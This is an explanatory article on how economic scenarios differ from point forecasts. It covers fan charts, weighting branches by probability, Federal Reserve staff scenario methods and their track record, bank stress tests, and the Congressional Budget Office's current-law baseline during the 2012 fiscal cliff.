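# Economic scenarios and point forecasts: how they differ, and how to keep readers from confusing them

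## What separates a scenario from a forecast

Central banks, finance ministries, budget offices and private analysts publish figures for future inflation, output and unemployment. Some are forecasts, which the author expects to be roughly right. Others are scenarios, in which the author works out what would follow if some event happened, such as a new tariff or the closure of a shipping route. The author may think that event quite unlikely.

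Scenarios and forecasts look alike in print. Both usually appear as a line that continues from the latest data, with the conditions in a footnote or a box some pages away. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, 2013), background material for a workshop, notes that many users "promptly drop or ignore the cautionary language" and treat the line as a prediction. Its examples came from energy agencies, but economic projections have the same format and similar caveats.

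### The terms

A point forecast is a single number, or a single path of numbers, that a forecaster gives as the central expectation, with no range or probabilities attached. An economist who says only that she expects inflation of 2.4% at the end of next year is giving one. The number summarizes a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster gives to all possible values. A fan chart draws that distribution as shaded bands around a central path, much like the cone that television stations draw around a hurricane's likely track. The bands widen with distance because the forecaster knows less about later quarters. The best-known economic fan chart comes from the Bank of England, which has published its inflation forecast as a probability distribution since February 1996 (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, *The Inflation Report projections*).

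Statements about the future also differ in whether they depend on a stated assumption. An unconditional forecast says what will happen, averaging over everything that could happen. Someone who tells friends to expect her at about six is making one, because she has roughly averaged over the traffic, the weather and the chance of a cancelled train. A conditional projection says what would happen if a stated assumption held. She makes one if she says she will arrive at half past five provided she catches the ten past four train. That projection can be sound even if she misses the train and arrives at seven.

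The European Central Bank's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* projects inflation of 3.0% for 2026. Staff at the bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks based this figure on a conditioning assumption, a path they fix in advance and feed into the projection. They assumed that energy prices, which war in the Middle East had pushed up, would fall fairly quickly, in line with futures prices (prices agreed today for later delivery). The ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters is closer to an unconditional forecast, since it asks outside economists how likely they think various outcomes are. Their average inflation forecast for 2026 was 2.7%. They answered some weeks earlier, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of the energy assumption.

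A branch is any one path in a published set of projections, and the baseline is the branch against which the author measures the others. A scenario is a conditional projection that starts from different assumptions than the baseline and explains how causes lead to the outcome. For a couple, the baseline might be a yearly budget based on two salaries, and a scenario might be a calculation of how long their savings would last if one of them lost a job in March. In the ECB's June 2026 set, projected inflation for 2027 was 2.3% in the baseline and 5.3% in the severe scenario, which had a larger and longer energy shock and a stronger response from wages.

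A baseline is not necessarily the most likely path. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a baseline in its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* as any datum against which one measures change. The baseline emission paths in the glossary of the IPCC (2014) assume no climate policy beyond what is already in force or in law, and the IPCC describes them as counterfactuals for comparison, explicitly not as predictions. Under the DDC definitions, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", even though the projected values stay the same.

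Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* that a scenario shows policymakers how a financial crisis might cause a recession but not how likely that is, while a predictive distribution shows that the risk of recession has risen but not why. A fan chart, which draws such a distribution around a single central path, also works poorly when the possible outcomes are distinct. In 2020, for example, a vaccine would either arrive in time or not, and a forecast halfway between those outcomes described neither of them.

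### How the branches add up

Arithmetic connects the conditional branches to the unconditional forecast. Suppose an analyst sees three possibilities for next year. Energy prices settle, and inflation is 2.0%. They stay high, and inflation is 3.5%. Or they jump again and wages chase them, and inflation is 6.0%. The analyst gives these conditions probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The unconditional expectation is the sum of each branch's outcome times the probability of its conditions:

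expected inflation = Σ P(conditions of branch *j*) × inflation in branch *j*

= (0.45 × 2.0) + (0.35 × 3.5) + (0.20 × 6.0)

= 0.900 + 1.225 + 1.200 = 3.325, or about 3.3%

So the analyst's most likely value (the mode) is 2.0%. The median, the value at which the running total of probability passes one half, is 3.5%. The mean is 3.3%, which happens in none of the branches. Each of these has a fair claim to the word "central", and which one is best depends on how one counts mistakes:

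| Number given as the forecast | Chance of being exactly right | Average miss (percentage points) | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (mode) | 45% | 1.33 | 3.99 |
| 3.5 (median) | 35% | 1.18 | 2.26 |
| 3.3 (mean) | 0% | 1.19 | 2.23 |

The best point forecast is the mode if only an exact hit counts, the median if misses count in proportion to their size, and the mean if large misses count disproportionately. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore argues that it is not meaningful to ask people for a point forecast without specifying which kind, and then grade it with a score they weren't told about. Forecasters need to know beforehand either the score or which of the three to report.

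This ambiguity can lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether inflation is heading too low. In February 2011, when the Bank of England's inflation target was 2%, its forecast for inflation two years ahead had a mode of 1.62%, below target, and a mean of 2.02%, just above it, as the financial news site ForexLive reported at the time. The two measures also differed in August 2024, when the Bank's modal forecasts for two and three years ahead were 1.7% and 1.5% but the means were 2.0% and 1.8%. The market news service MNI highlighted this gap in *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024). When the Bank judges the risks to be balanced, the mode, median and mean are identical, as in the inflation figures for every date in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report fan charts* (2017).

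Most forecasters do not say whether their forecast is a mean, a median or a mode, and they seem to differ in which they use. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, tested nearly 4,000 forecasts that American survey respondents made of their own earnings. These were consistent with rational forecasts of the mode, but not of the mean or median. Forecasts of economic growth by the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, behaved like means rather than modes. So when a household and a central bank each say what they "expect", the household may mean the most likely outcome and the bank the probability-weighted average of possible outcomes.

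The formula requires conditions that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility. Adrian and colleagues add that all the branches, and the overall distribution, must come from the same model. Few published sets meet these requirements, because authors usually pick a handful of instructive cases and leave the rest of the future uncovered. Averaging the lines on a chart of such a set gives a result with no clear meaning. Statistical methods exist for weighting incomplete sets, but the weights usually cannot be read as probabilities.

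### A difference of degree

If the probabilities in the example change to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the expected rate drops to 2.2%, and the branch in which energy prices settle is only 0.2 points away from the unconditional forecast, instead of 1.3. When the conditions are nearly certain, a conditional projection is a forecast for most purposes. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) contains a statistical example, with scenarios that fix the probability of a recession at the start of the forecast period. Setting that probability to 25% is a mild enough condition that the scenario comes out close to the model's unconditional forecast.

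Every economic forecast also depends on conditions. The ECB's June 2025 projections assumed that US tariffs on European goods would stay at the level announced on 9 April, and its June 2026 projections assumed a constant exchange rate for the whole period. The interest rate is an especially awkward assumption for a central bank, because it affects inflation and the bank itself sets it. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) describes three solutions: hold the rate constant, use the path that financial markets expect, or publish the bank's own path. The Bank of England uses the market path, which Coroneo shows has been a poor guide to the Bank's later decisions. In 2010–11 markets expected rate rises that never came, and in the most recent years they kept expecting looser policy than the Bank delivered.

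Fan charts also depend on assumptions. In November 2017 the Bank of England published one fan chart for unemployment on its usual interest-rate assumption and another on a constant rate of 0.5%. Each chart gives a full set of probabilities, but they hold only if interest rates follow the assumed path. Even a purely statistical distribution that assumes no path for any variable depends on the model and the period of history used to produce it. A wholly unconditional forecast is therefore better thought of as an ideal that forecasters approach without reaching. When policymakers disagree about which distribution to trust, Adrian and colleagues advise reporting the results under each.

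The remaining differences between a forecast and a scenario are how likely the author thinks the conditions are and whether the author endorses them. A central bank may endorse the market's interest-rate path as a reasonable technical assumption without expecting to follow it. ECB staff wrote that their June 2026 scenarios were "not forecasts" and gave them no probabilities. They present the baseline as their projection, though it depends on a fairly quick end to the conflict. The Governing Council, which sets interest rates, does not endorse even the baseline, according to the ECB's *About the macroeconomic projections*. Yet *Macroeconomic projections*, the bank's general web page, describes these exercises as ones that "aim to predict" the state of the economy.

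The conditions matter a good deal in practice, at least for inflation. The ECB estimates that unforeseen changes in energy prices accounted for about 60% of its short-term inflation errors in 2025 and 70% in the first quarter of 2026, although energy makes up less than a tenth of the inflation basket. The projections therefore missed largely because the assumed energy prices did not hold. This is a fair defence of the staff's models, but it is less help to someone who took the baseline as a forecast of inflation.

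The June 2026 baseline also illustrates how a central path can differ from the average of possible outcomes. ECB staff used the prices of options (contracts that pay out if a price moves far enough) to estimate how far energy prices might stray from the baseline. An energy price path at the 5th percentile would lower inflation in 2027 by 1.2 percentage points, while an equally unlikely high path, at the 95th, would raise it by 2.1. Because the upward risk is larger, average inflation across all energy price paths would probably be above the baseline of 2.3%. Option prices partly reflect what traders will pay for insurance, so they are not exact measures of probability, but the direction is plausible.

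### Why a single path almost never comes true

Even the best single guess at a path will almost certainly be wrong in its details. If a coin weighted to land heads 60% of the time is tossed ten times, the most likely sequence is ten heads in a row, because heads is more likely on every toss. But the probability of that sequence is only 0.6%, which is 0.6 multiplied by itself ten times. About two-thirds of the time, the coin would give five, six or seven heads, in some mixed order.

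An economic projection is in the same position, with each extra quarter or variable adding another toss. The forecaster knows that shocks will come but has no reason to put one in any particular quarter, so the projected line tends to be smooth. In the ECB's June 2026 baseline, inflation falls to 2.3% by the second quarter of 2027 and stays around 2.0% after that. Actual inflation is less steady, and before the pandemic the ECB's inflation projections missed by an average of 0.3 percentage points just one quarter ahead.

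For a quantity that can take any value on a scale, any exact value has a probability of zero, and so does any exact line through the space of possible futures, as Morgan (2010) notes in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future*. Intervals can have probabilities, so it makes sense to ask how likely inflation is to fall between 1.5% and 2.5%, but not how likely it is to be precisely 2.0%.

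In the three-branch example, 0.20 is therefore the probability that energy prices jump again and wages follow, not the probability of a 6.0% reading. Many paths meet that condition, so the 6.0% has to be the average outcome across all of them. If the analyst uses the most dramatic path instead, the formula will give an expected rate that is too high. Adrian and colleagues also treat scenario assumptions as regions. An assumption such as "oil prices are elevated" can hold along many paths, even if the chart shows only one.

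Morgan warns that adding detail to a scenario's story makes it seem more probable to most people, although each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. A vivid scenario with monthly figures can therefore seem more like a forecast than a bare range does, yet be far less likely to happen.

### Who uses which format

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has counted what they publish. Its paper *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (Bell, Chavaz and colleagues, 2026) covers the policy statements and reports of 25 central banks for 2006, 2012, 2019 and 2025.

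| Format | Share of the 25 banks, earlier | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan charts | around 75% (2019) | almost 75% |
| Written discussion of risks | about half (2006) | almost 70% |
| Scenarios with figures | about 25% (before the pandemic) | around 45% |

Scenarios have gained most since the pandemic, but in this sample the increase is only about five banks. The count also includes banks that publish scenarios only occasionally. Australia's central bank has recently published them in two of its reports each year. About as many banks publish fan charts as before, but some now feature them less prominently. Norway's central bank opens its report with point forecasts and shows the fan charts near the end, in a discussion of past errors.

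Central banks use scenarios internally much more often than they publish them. *Scenario analysis widely used to assess risk but communication varies* reports a 2025 survey by the trade publication Central Banking, in which 42 of 47 central banks (89.4%) used scenario analysis in making monetary policy. Fewer than half published the alternative forecasts they produced. The two surveys cover different sets of banks but roughly agree on how many publish.

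Central banks are even more guarded about the interest-rate assumption. Central Banking's *Most key projection models capture policy rates* reports a 2026 survey of central banks' economics departments, in which 61.3% had the policy rate in their modelling framework. Only three of those departments published the resulting rate forecast.

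## How Federal Reserve staff build alternative scenarios

The Federal Reserve has the longest continuous record of scenario work of any central bank, though its staff write for policymakers, not the public. Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, Federal Reserve Board staff send members a confidential briefing on the economy. The briefing was called the Greenbook until 2010 and the Tealbook after that, and the Fed releases each one about five years later. In *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026) found 1,265 staff scenarios in the released material.

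The earliest alternative scenarios date from April 1968, just after an international arrangement to manage the price of gold collapsed. Robert Solomon, who ran the Federal Reserve Board's international division, sketched one future in which confidence in the gold price returned and another in which the turmoil resumed. Later scenarios included far more numbers, and staff came to build them in a fairly standard way.

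### From baseline to branch

Staff begin with the baseline, which a large team assembles from incoming data, several models and a good deal of judgment. The team's leaders have long described it as a mode, or most likely path, so staff must make yes-or-no choices about what to include. At the December 2016 meeting, someone asked how staff had decided to include new assumptions about taxes and spending. Stephanie Aaronson, of the Board's research division, replied that because the forecast was modal, "we need to write down something specific".

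Next, staff choose a risk, such as a loss of consumer confidence, and express it as one or more shocks. FRB/US, the Board's main model of the American economy since 1996, has hundreds of equations, each relating one variable to others. An equation for consumer spending, for example, might include income, wealth and interest rates. Actual spending never matches the equation's prediction exactly, and the difference is the shock. To represent a loss of confidence, staff can set that difference to, say, minus 1% for four quarters.

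They then run the model with the shock and without it. The difference between the two runs is the impulse response, which traces how far each variable moves from where it would otherwise have been. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025), in *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, define it in the same way, as the difference between forecasts that assume different shocks. Staff add this difference to the baseline:

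branch = baseline + (model run with the shock − model run without it)

The subtraction matters because the model's own forecast can be far from the staff's. In December 2018, staff expected the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2019, while FRB/US on its own gave 1.1%, according to Adrian and colleagues. If staff had published the model run itself, growth in every scenario would have started 1.3 points below the staff's baseline, before any shock. The subtraction removes that gap, so each scenario combines the staff's judgment about where the economy is heading with the model's estimate of how it would react to a shock.

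Most of the models that staff use to build alternative scenarios are linear or close to it. In a linear model, doubling a shock doubles the response, reversing a shock gives an equal and opposite response, and the responses to separate shocks add up. In the March 1995 Greenbook, for example, a stronger dollar lowered that year's growth by 0.3 percentage points and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, by 0.5 points, while a weaker dollar raised them by the same amounts.

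A financial crash may do more harm than a boom of the same size does good, so Pfarrhofer and Stelzer use a more flexible model, built from many small decision trees. Its responses can vary with the size and direction of the shock and with the state of the economy when the shock hits.

### The same inflation with opposite growth

Suppose that baseline inflation and growth are both 2.0% for two years, and that interest rates stay on their baseline path. The table uses invented responses to one unit of extra demand (households save less, say) and one unit of lost supply (productivity is lower than expected). The demand branch has two units of extra demand, and the supply branch has one unit of lost supply.

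| | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Growth, year 1 | Growth, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Response to one unit of extra demand | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Response to one unit of lost supply | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Demand branch | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Supply branch | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

In the first year of the demand branch, inflation is 2.0 + (2 × 0.4) = 2.8%, and growth is 2.0 + (2 × 0.5) = 3.0%. Growth dips in the second year because the extra spending is fading, although output is still higher than in the baseline. In the supply branch, first-year inflation is also 2.8%, but growth is only 1.2%, so someone who saw only the inflation chart could not tell the two branches apart. If both shocks hit at once, inflation would be 3.6% and growth 2.2%, and someone who saw only the growth figure would think very little had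 happened.

A central bank needs to know whether extra demand or lost supply is raising inflation, because higher interest rates would bring both inflation and output back towards the baseline in the first case, but would lower inflation and weaken output further in the second. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* presents a similar pair of scenarios from an estimated model. Inflation rises in both, but the paths of GDP differ sharply.

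### Whether interest rates respond

Central banks normally respond to rising inflation by changing interest rates, so staff must decide how rates change in a scenario. They usually apply a policy rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and economic slack, with coefficients estimated from the Fed's past behaviour. This makes the calculation circular, because inflation and the interest rate each depend on the other.

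Suppose a shock would add 2 points to inflation if rates did not move. The rule raises rates by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, and each point on rates takes two-thirds of a point off inflation. Then:

extra inflation = 2 − ⅔ × (1.5 × extra inflation) = 2 − extra inflation

In the solution, inflation is 1 point higher and interest rates are 1.5 points higher. The policy response also halves the effect in an illustration by BIS economists, where a demand shock worth 2 points of inflation over two years adds only about 1 point once policy responds. On a chart, the result would look like a serious surge in inflation without the policy response but only a modest forecast miss with it.

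The BIS economists point out that if the published inflation path stays close to the central forecast, some people will ask why interest rates need to rise, even though inflation stays low in the scenario only because rates rise. An estimated rule may also be a poor guide to what a central bank would do, since it leaves out much of what policymakers consider, such as financial conditions.

Fed staff sometimes show the same shock under two policies. The September 2018 Tealbook included a scenario with higher trade barriers, in which the economy shrinks by 0.3% in 2019. In a second version, policymakers "see through" the tariffs, meaning they do not react to the direct effect on prices, and the economy grows by 0.4%. The change in policy therefore adds 0.7 percentage points to growth, about a quarter of the 2.8-point gap between the first version and the baseline. Officials can still refer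 to such scenarios years later, as Fed chair Jerome Powell did when reporters asked about tariffs in December 2024.

### Fixing a path or fixing its cause

Analysts can fix the path of an observable variable, such as an oil price of $120 a barrel for a year, and use the model to solve for the shocks that would produce it, instead of starting from a shock. Waggoner and Zha (1999) developed a standard method for this. Its central path uses the most likely combination of shocks, given how large each kind usually is.

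The earlier example shows what this involves. Suppose one unit is a typical shock of each kind (one standard deviation), the two kinds are independent, and each follows a bell curve. An analyst fixes first-year inflation at 2.8% and says nothing about the cause. Many combinations would produce that figure, and the most likely is the one with the smallest sum of squares:

| Source of the 2.8% inflation | Units of extra demand | Units of lost supply | Sum of squares | Growth, year 1 |
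|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand alone | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Supply alone | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Most likely mix | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The method would give growth of 1.6%. Most of the inflation comes from lost supply, but the solution also includes a little extra demand that the analyst never mentioned. If the analyst had a pure supply disruption in mind, that growth figure is 0.4 percentage points too high.

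Antolin-Diaz and colleagues (2021) developed a version in which the analyst can fix the path and also restrict which shocks may produce it. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, extend this to large models. They apply it to a model with 37 US variables and ten kinds of economic shock, assuming a path for the oil price after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. When they fix only the price, the model combines an oil shock with a boom in demand. When they require the oil shock alone to produce the same prices, inflation is higher and growth is slower, though median growth is still positive.

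Which version is better depends on what the analyst knows. An analyst who knows only that oil is likely to be expensive can fix its price and leave the cause open. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer prove that the resulting forecast does not depend on how the economist distinguishes between kinds of shock, which is an advantage because the data alone cannot settle how to distinguish them. But if the scenario is about a blocked shipping route, a demand boom does not make sense as the cause of the high price. The analyst should then specify an oil supply shock as the cause, and accept that the forecast depends on a theory of what such a shock does.

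The conditions can be hard, meaning the variable follows an exact path, or soft, meaning it only has to stay within a range, such as oil between $110 and $130. In the traditional method, an oil price assumed for December can affect the forecast for the preceding March. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer instead let each quarter's forecast depend only on conditions up to that quarter. The two methods usually give similar results for quarterly data in the form economists normally use, but their results diverge when the effects of shocks last a long time.

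### How large to make the shock

Neither the story nor the model determines how severe a scenario should be, and *Evolving approaches* describes the trade-off in choosing. Mild scenarios that stay close to the central forecast are more likely but add little information, while severe ones illustrate the risks better but can seem too unlikely to matter. The supply scenario in the BIS illustration needs an unusually large run of shocks, and shocks of a more normal size would have left it much closer to the central forecast.

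Attributing a scenario to a single cause at least shows how extreme its assumption is. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer find that an oil shock alone would have to be about six standard deviations in the first quarter to produce the assumed prices. If oil shocks followed a bell curve, one that large would occur about once in a billion quarters. War closed the strait in 2026, so the bell curve probably understates the chance of very large oil shocks. Such a figure is still a useful warning that the scenario is far outside the data used to estimate the model.

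### Fifty years of staff scenarios

Fed staff built more scenarios as new models became available. In the 1970s they mainly used an early model to study taxes and spending, and in the 1980s they added exchange rates. FOMC members were sometimes skeptical of the results. "Nobody has to believe these numbers", Fed governor Alan Blinder said in 1994, adding that he did not know where else to get any. The FRB/US model, introduced two years later, let staff add scenarios rapidly, and by the 2000s a typical briefing had six or seven alternatives. Staff usually based each one on a single model plus some judgment, and put far less work into it than into the baseline.

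The scenarios also became more elaborate. In a November 1999 scenario, a 20% fall in share prices cut growth in 2000 from 3.5% to 2.4% only by making households poorer. A similar scenario in June 2018 included higher risk premiums, tighter credit and weaker confidence, and interest rates fell to their lower limit.

Herbst and colleagues sorted the scenarios into six categories by type of shock. They had a language model do an initial sort based on the staff's descriptions, then reviewed and corrected the results.

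| Category | Examples | Usual effect after a year, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate demand | Housing Slump, Faster Recovery | Growth and inflation move in the same direction |
| Aggregate supply | Faster Productivity Growth, Greater Supply-Side Damage | Growth and inflation move in opposite directions |
| External and global | Higher Oil Prices, Stronger Dollar | Varies widely |
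| Financial markets | Stock Market Correction, Higher Bond Premiums | Mainly growth |
| Fiscal and regulatory | Fiscal Cliff, Political Gridlock | Mainly growth |
| Public expectations | Unanchored Inflation Expectations | Mainly inflation |

Staff generally covered a broad range of outcomes. Of the 168 briefings since 2000, 88% had scenarios in at least three of the four combinations of higher or lower growth and higher or lower inflation. But the mix of scenarios did not reflect the staff's view of the odds. From 2008, staff also circulated within the Fed a short judgment on whether the risks leaned up or down, and they did not include more downside scenarios when they thought the risks to growth leaned down. A policymaker could therefore have learned little about which side of the baseline was more likely by counting the scenarios on each side.

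Herbst and colleagues then checked which path, the baseline or one of the alternatives, came closest to actual growth and core inflation over the year following each meeting from 2000 to the start of the pandemic. The baseline came closest 16% of the time, barely more than the 14% expected from picking one of seven paths at random.

This result does not show that the baseline was a poor forecast, because a central path with alternatives on both sides can easily be closest to the outcome less often than either of them and still be the best single guess. Suppose growth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 4%, the baseline is 2%, and the alternatives are 1% and 3%. The baseline is closest only when growth lands between 1.5% and 2.5%, which happens 25% of the time, while each alternative is closest 37.5% of the time. Yet someone who always used the baseline would miss by 1.0 point on average,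 compared with 1.25 points for someone who always used either alternative.

The titles of the scenarios that came closest to actual outcomes suggest that staff sometimes identified the right risks. They include "11,000 Wilshire" in February 2000 (named after a level of a share index, shortly before the market fell), "Housing Slump" in June 2006 and "Business Pessimism" in March 2007. Scenarios about financial markets were consistently more accurate than the baseline from 2006 to 2009. But the projected sizes were often wrong, and during the financial crisis and the pandemic even the closest scenario could miss by more than 2.5 points on the combined measure of growth and inflation.

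A scenario can also closely match two numbers even if its story is wrong. In 2018 the closest scenario was "Recession", from the March briefing, although no recession began within the next year. The timing of the projected slump may explain this. In the September 2018 briefing, the "Recession" scenario had the same growth as the baseline through 2020 and slumped only in 2021. If the March version had a similar shape, a test at one year could not meaningfully distinguish it from the baseline. In October 2019 "Recession" was closest again, and a recession did follow, but a pandemic caused it.

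### The December 2007 set

In December 2007 the American housing market was in decline and banks had become wary of lending to each other. The Board's staff gave the FOMC a baseline and seven domestic alternatives, all built with FRB/US. Adrian and colleagues report the growth that each implied for 2008:

| Branch | Growth in 2008 (%) | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3 | – |
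| Greater housing correction | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| Stronger demand with better exports | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| More room to grow (faster potential output) | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| Greater cost pressures | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Interest rates as futures markets expected | 1.6 | +0.3 |

Interest rates followed an estimated policy rule in every alternative scenario but the last. For that one, staff used the path that traders expected, so the extra growth came from lower rates. Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, noticed that these rate cuts of more than a percentage point seemed to have almost no drawbacks, because they barely raised inflation by the end of 2009. David Stockton, the Board's research director, told the committee that the drawbacks would appear just after the period shown, and that staff planned to extend the scenarios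 for this reason.

The credit crunch was the only scenario in which output fell. Staff based the size of the crunch on the early 1990s, when strained banks cut back on lending. Their baseline already included some tightening of credit, but not enough for them to call it a crunch. After Fed governor Randall Kroszner suggested spreading the shock out, Stockton conceded that it was a big one to pack into a short time.

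Stockton also said that a housing correction and a credit crunch would not be independent in the real world, though the set presented them separately. Adding the two differences, as a linear model allows, lowers 2008 growth by 2.1 points, to −0.8%. The economy entered recession that same month, and output fell even further over the course of 2008, by more than 2%.

Adrian and colleagues blame both the design of the scenarios and the model. FRB/US could not represent the feedback that makes a financial crisis so destructive, in which falling prices force investors to sell, their sales push prices down further, and lenders withdraw. Staff could have produced a deep recession by feeding in an enormous shock, but inflation and interest rates might then have moved implausibly, because the model would have simulated a panic as a very large ordinary downturn. Stockton told the FOMC much the same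 at the time, calling the standard models' treatment of finance "very rudimentary".

The credit-crunch scenario was still of some use to policymakers. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, said the economy would most likely barely avoid recession, but she cited the scenario as an illustration of what she feared and said the risk of recession no longer seemed remote. Stockton was more comfortable with the baseline. He acknowledged that it might look like the average of two more extreme outcomes, a strong rebound and an outright recession, but he still thought muddling through was more plausible than either.

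Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were more pessimistic, putting the chance of falling output in 2008 at roughly 15% when private forecasters saw little risk of it. They also used judgment to weight their own scenarios and combined them into a single distribution, which the Board's staff did not do. Adrian and colleagues have since weighted the Board's scenarios statistically. In the New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2007), the briefing for the bank's president, staff checked how sensitive their policy advice was to the choice of scenario and policy rule.

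### Bank stress tests

The Fed also writes scenarios for its stress tests. These are more extreme than the staff's scenarios for the FOMC because they are used to check whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Adrian and colleagues note that scenarios for monetary policy usually cover large but not extreme risks, while supervisors deliberately consider extreme ones. The Fed describes its stress-test scenarios as hypothetical and not as forecasts.

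The Fed also limits its own discretion over how severe the scenarios are. Under a framework it adopted in 2013, unemployment in the harshest scenario should rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. Unemployment that starts at 4% therefore has to rise by 6 points, while unemployment that starts at 8% has to rise by only 3 to 5 points, to a peak between 11% and 13%. The Fed later added a similar guide for house prices, which it measures relative to incomes.

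The 10% floor on peak unemployment is mainly there to keep the test from becoming easier in good times. Without it, low unemployment would tend to mean a lower peak in the scenario, and banks could pass with less capital just as risky lending was building up. With the floor, the assumed rise in unemployment is largest when the economy looks healthiest, which may be when most forecasters think such a rise is least likely.

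## The US budget baseline that assumes laws will not change

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget figures for the US Congress, has far less freedom to choose its assumptions than Federal Reserve staff do. A 1974 law requires it to report each year on federal spending, revenue and deficits. In its baseline projections, CBO assumes that tax and spending laws will generally not change. If a tax cut is due to expire in three years, the baseline shows taxes rising then, even if most people in Washington expect Congress to extend it.

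Current law does not settle everything, because Congress funds much of the government only one year at a time. A 1985 law fills most of the gaps. CBO's *Budgetary Outcomes Under Alternative Assumptions About Spending and Revenues*, a report from May 2023, explains the main rules:

| Part of the budget | What the baseline assumes |
|---|---|
| Temporary tax provisions | Most end on schedule |
| Benefit programs with an end date | Most continue |
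| Annual funding, such as for defence and parks | The latest amount, plus inflation |
| Benefits paid from trust funds | Full payment, even after a fund runs out |

A temporary tax cut therefore expires in the baseline, while a food-aid program with an end date continues. Reading the law more literally would give stranger results. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, estimated what would happen if Congress did nothing. In one version, debt fell to about 35% of GDP by 2030. But agencies would have no money, and CRFB's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* concludes that CBO's baseline is a much more useful benchmark.

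### Why a prediction would be a poor measuring rod

CBO uses the baseline to estimate what bills would cost. A bill's cost is the deficit with the bill minus the deficit without it, so CBO needs a fixed assumption about what happens without the bill. Suppose next year's deficit will be $900 billion if a tax cut expires and $1,000 billion if Congress extends it. Measured against current law, a bill to extend the cut costs $100 billion. If CBO instead predicted that Congress would extend the cut, the baseline would be $1,000 billion and the same bill would seem to cost nothing. If CBO put the chance of an extension at 80% and used the average, the baseline would be $980 billion and the bill would seem to cost $20 billion. The estimate would then depend on a prediction about what Congress will do. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*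 calls the baseline "a neutral benchmark", and it is neutral mainly in the sense that cost estimates measured against it don't depend on such predictions.

The economic projections have to assume the same laws as the budget figures, since tax revenue depends on the economy and the economy depends on taxes. CBO's 2005 brief *What Is a Current-Law Economic Baseline?* states that the outlook is "not intended to forecast what is most likely to happen". In January 2005, for instance, the administration had announced that it would request more money for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but Congress had not yet approved it. CBO had to leave that spending out, which it estimated lowered projected growth for 2005 by roughly half a percentage point.

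### The fiscal cliff of 2012

In 2012 the gap between current law and likely policy became unusually wide. Income tax cuts from 2001, 2003 and 2009 were due to end in January 2013, along with a payroll tax cut and emergency unemployment benefits. Automatic spending cuts were due to start, and Medicare's payments to doctors to fall sharply. People called the combination the fiscal cliff.

CBO's *An Update to the Budget and Economic Outlook*, published in August 2012, has two paths. The baseline includes all of these changes. The "alternative fiscal scenario" extends the expiring tax cuts other than the payroll tax cut, holds Medicare's payments to doctors steady, and cancels the automatic spending cuts.

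| | Current-law baseline | Alternative fiscal scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit, fiscal year 2013 | $641 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| Growth during 2013 | −0.5% | 1.7% |
| Unemployment, late 2013 | about 9% | about 8% |
| Average deficit, 2013–2022 | about 1% of GDP | about 5% of GDP |
| Debt held by the public, 2022 | 58% of GDP | 90% of GDP |

The baseline showed a weaker economy than the alternative scenario in 2013 but a stronger one later. In the alternative scenario, growth from 2018 to 2022 was slower and interest rates were higher, and CBO called the resulting debt unsustainable.

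CBO's wording did not always make the condition obvious. The August summary mentions current law and then says that the tightening "will lead to" what would probably count as a recession, while it uses "would" for the alternative. Someone who read only that sentence could easily have taken the recession as CBO's prediction. The Washington Times (2012) was clearer in May, introducing the figures with "If Congress does nothing". By November, CBO's *Economic Effects of Policies Contributing to Fiscal Tightening in 2013* also put an "if" before the projected fall in output.

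In January 2013, Congress passed a last-minute law that kept most of the income tax cuts and delayed the automatic spending cuts by two months. Some of the tightening remained because the payroll tax cut and some tax cuts for people with high incomes ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The “Fiscal Cliff”* (2013). The automatic cuts began after the delay, and CBO estimated that they would lower spending by $42 billion that fiscal year. In February, CBO projected slow growth for 2013 instead of a recession.

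No recession came. Unemployment was 6.7% in December 2013, and the deficit for the fiscal year was about $680 billion.

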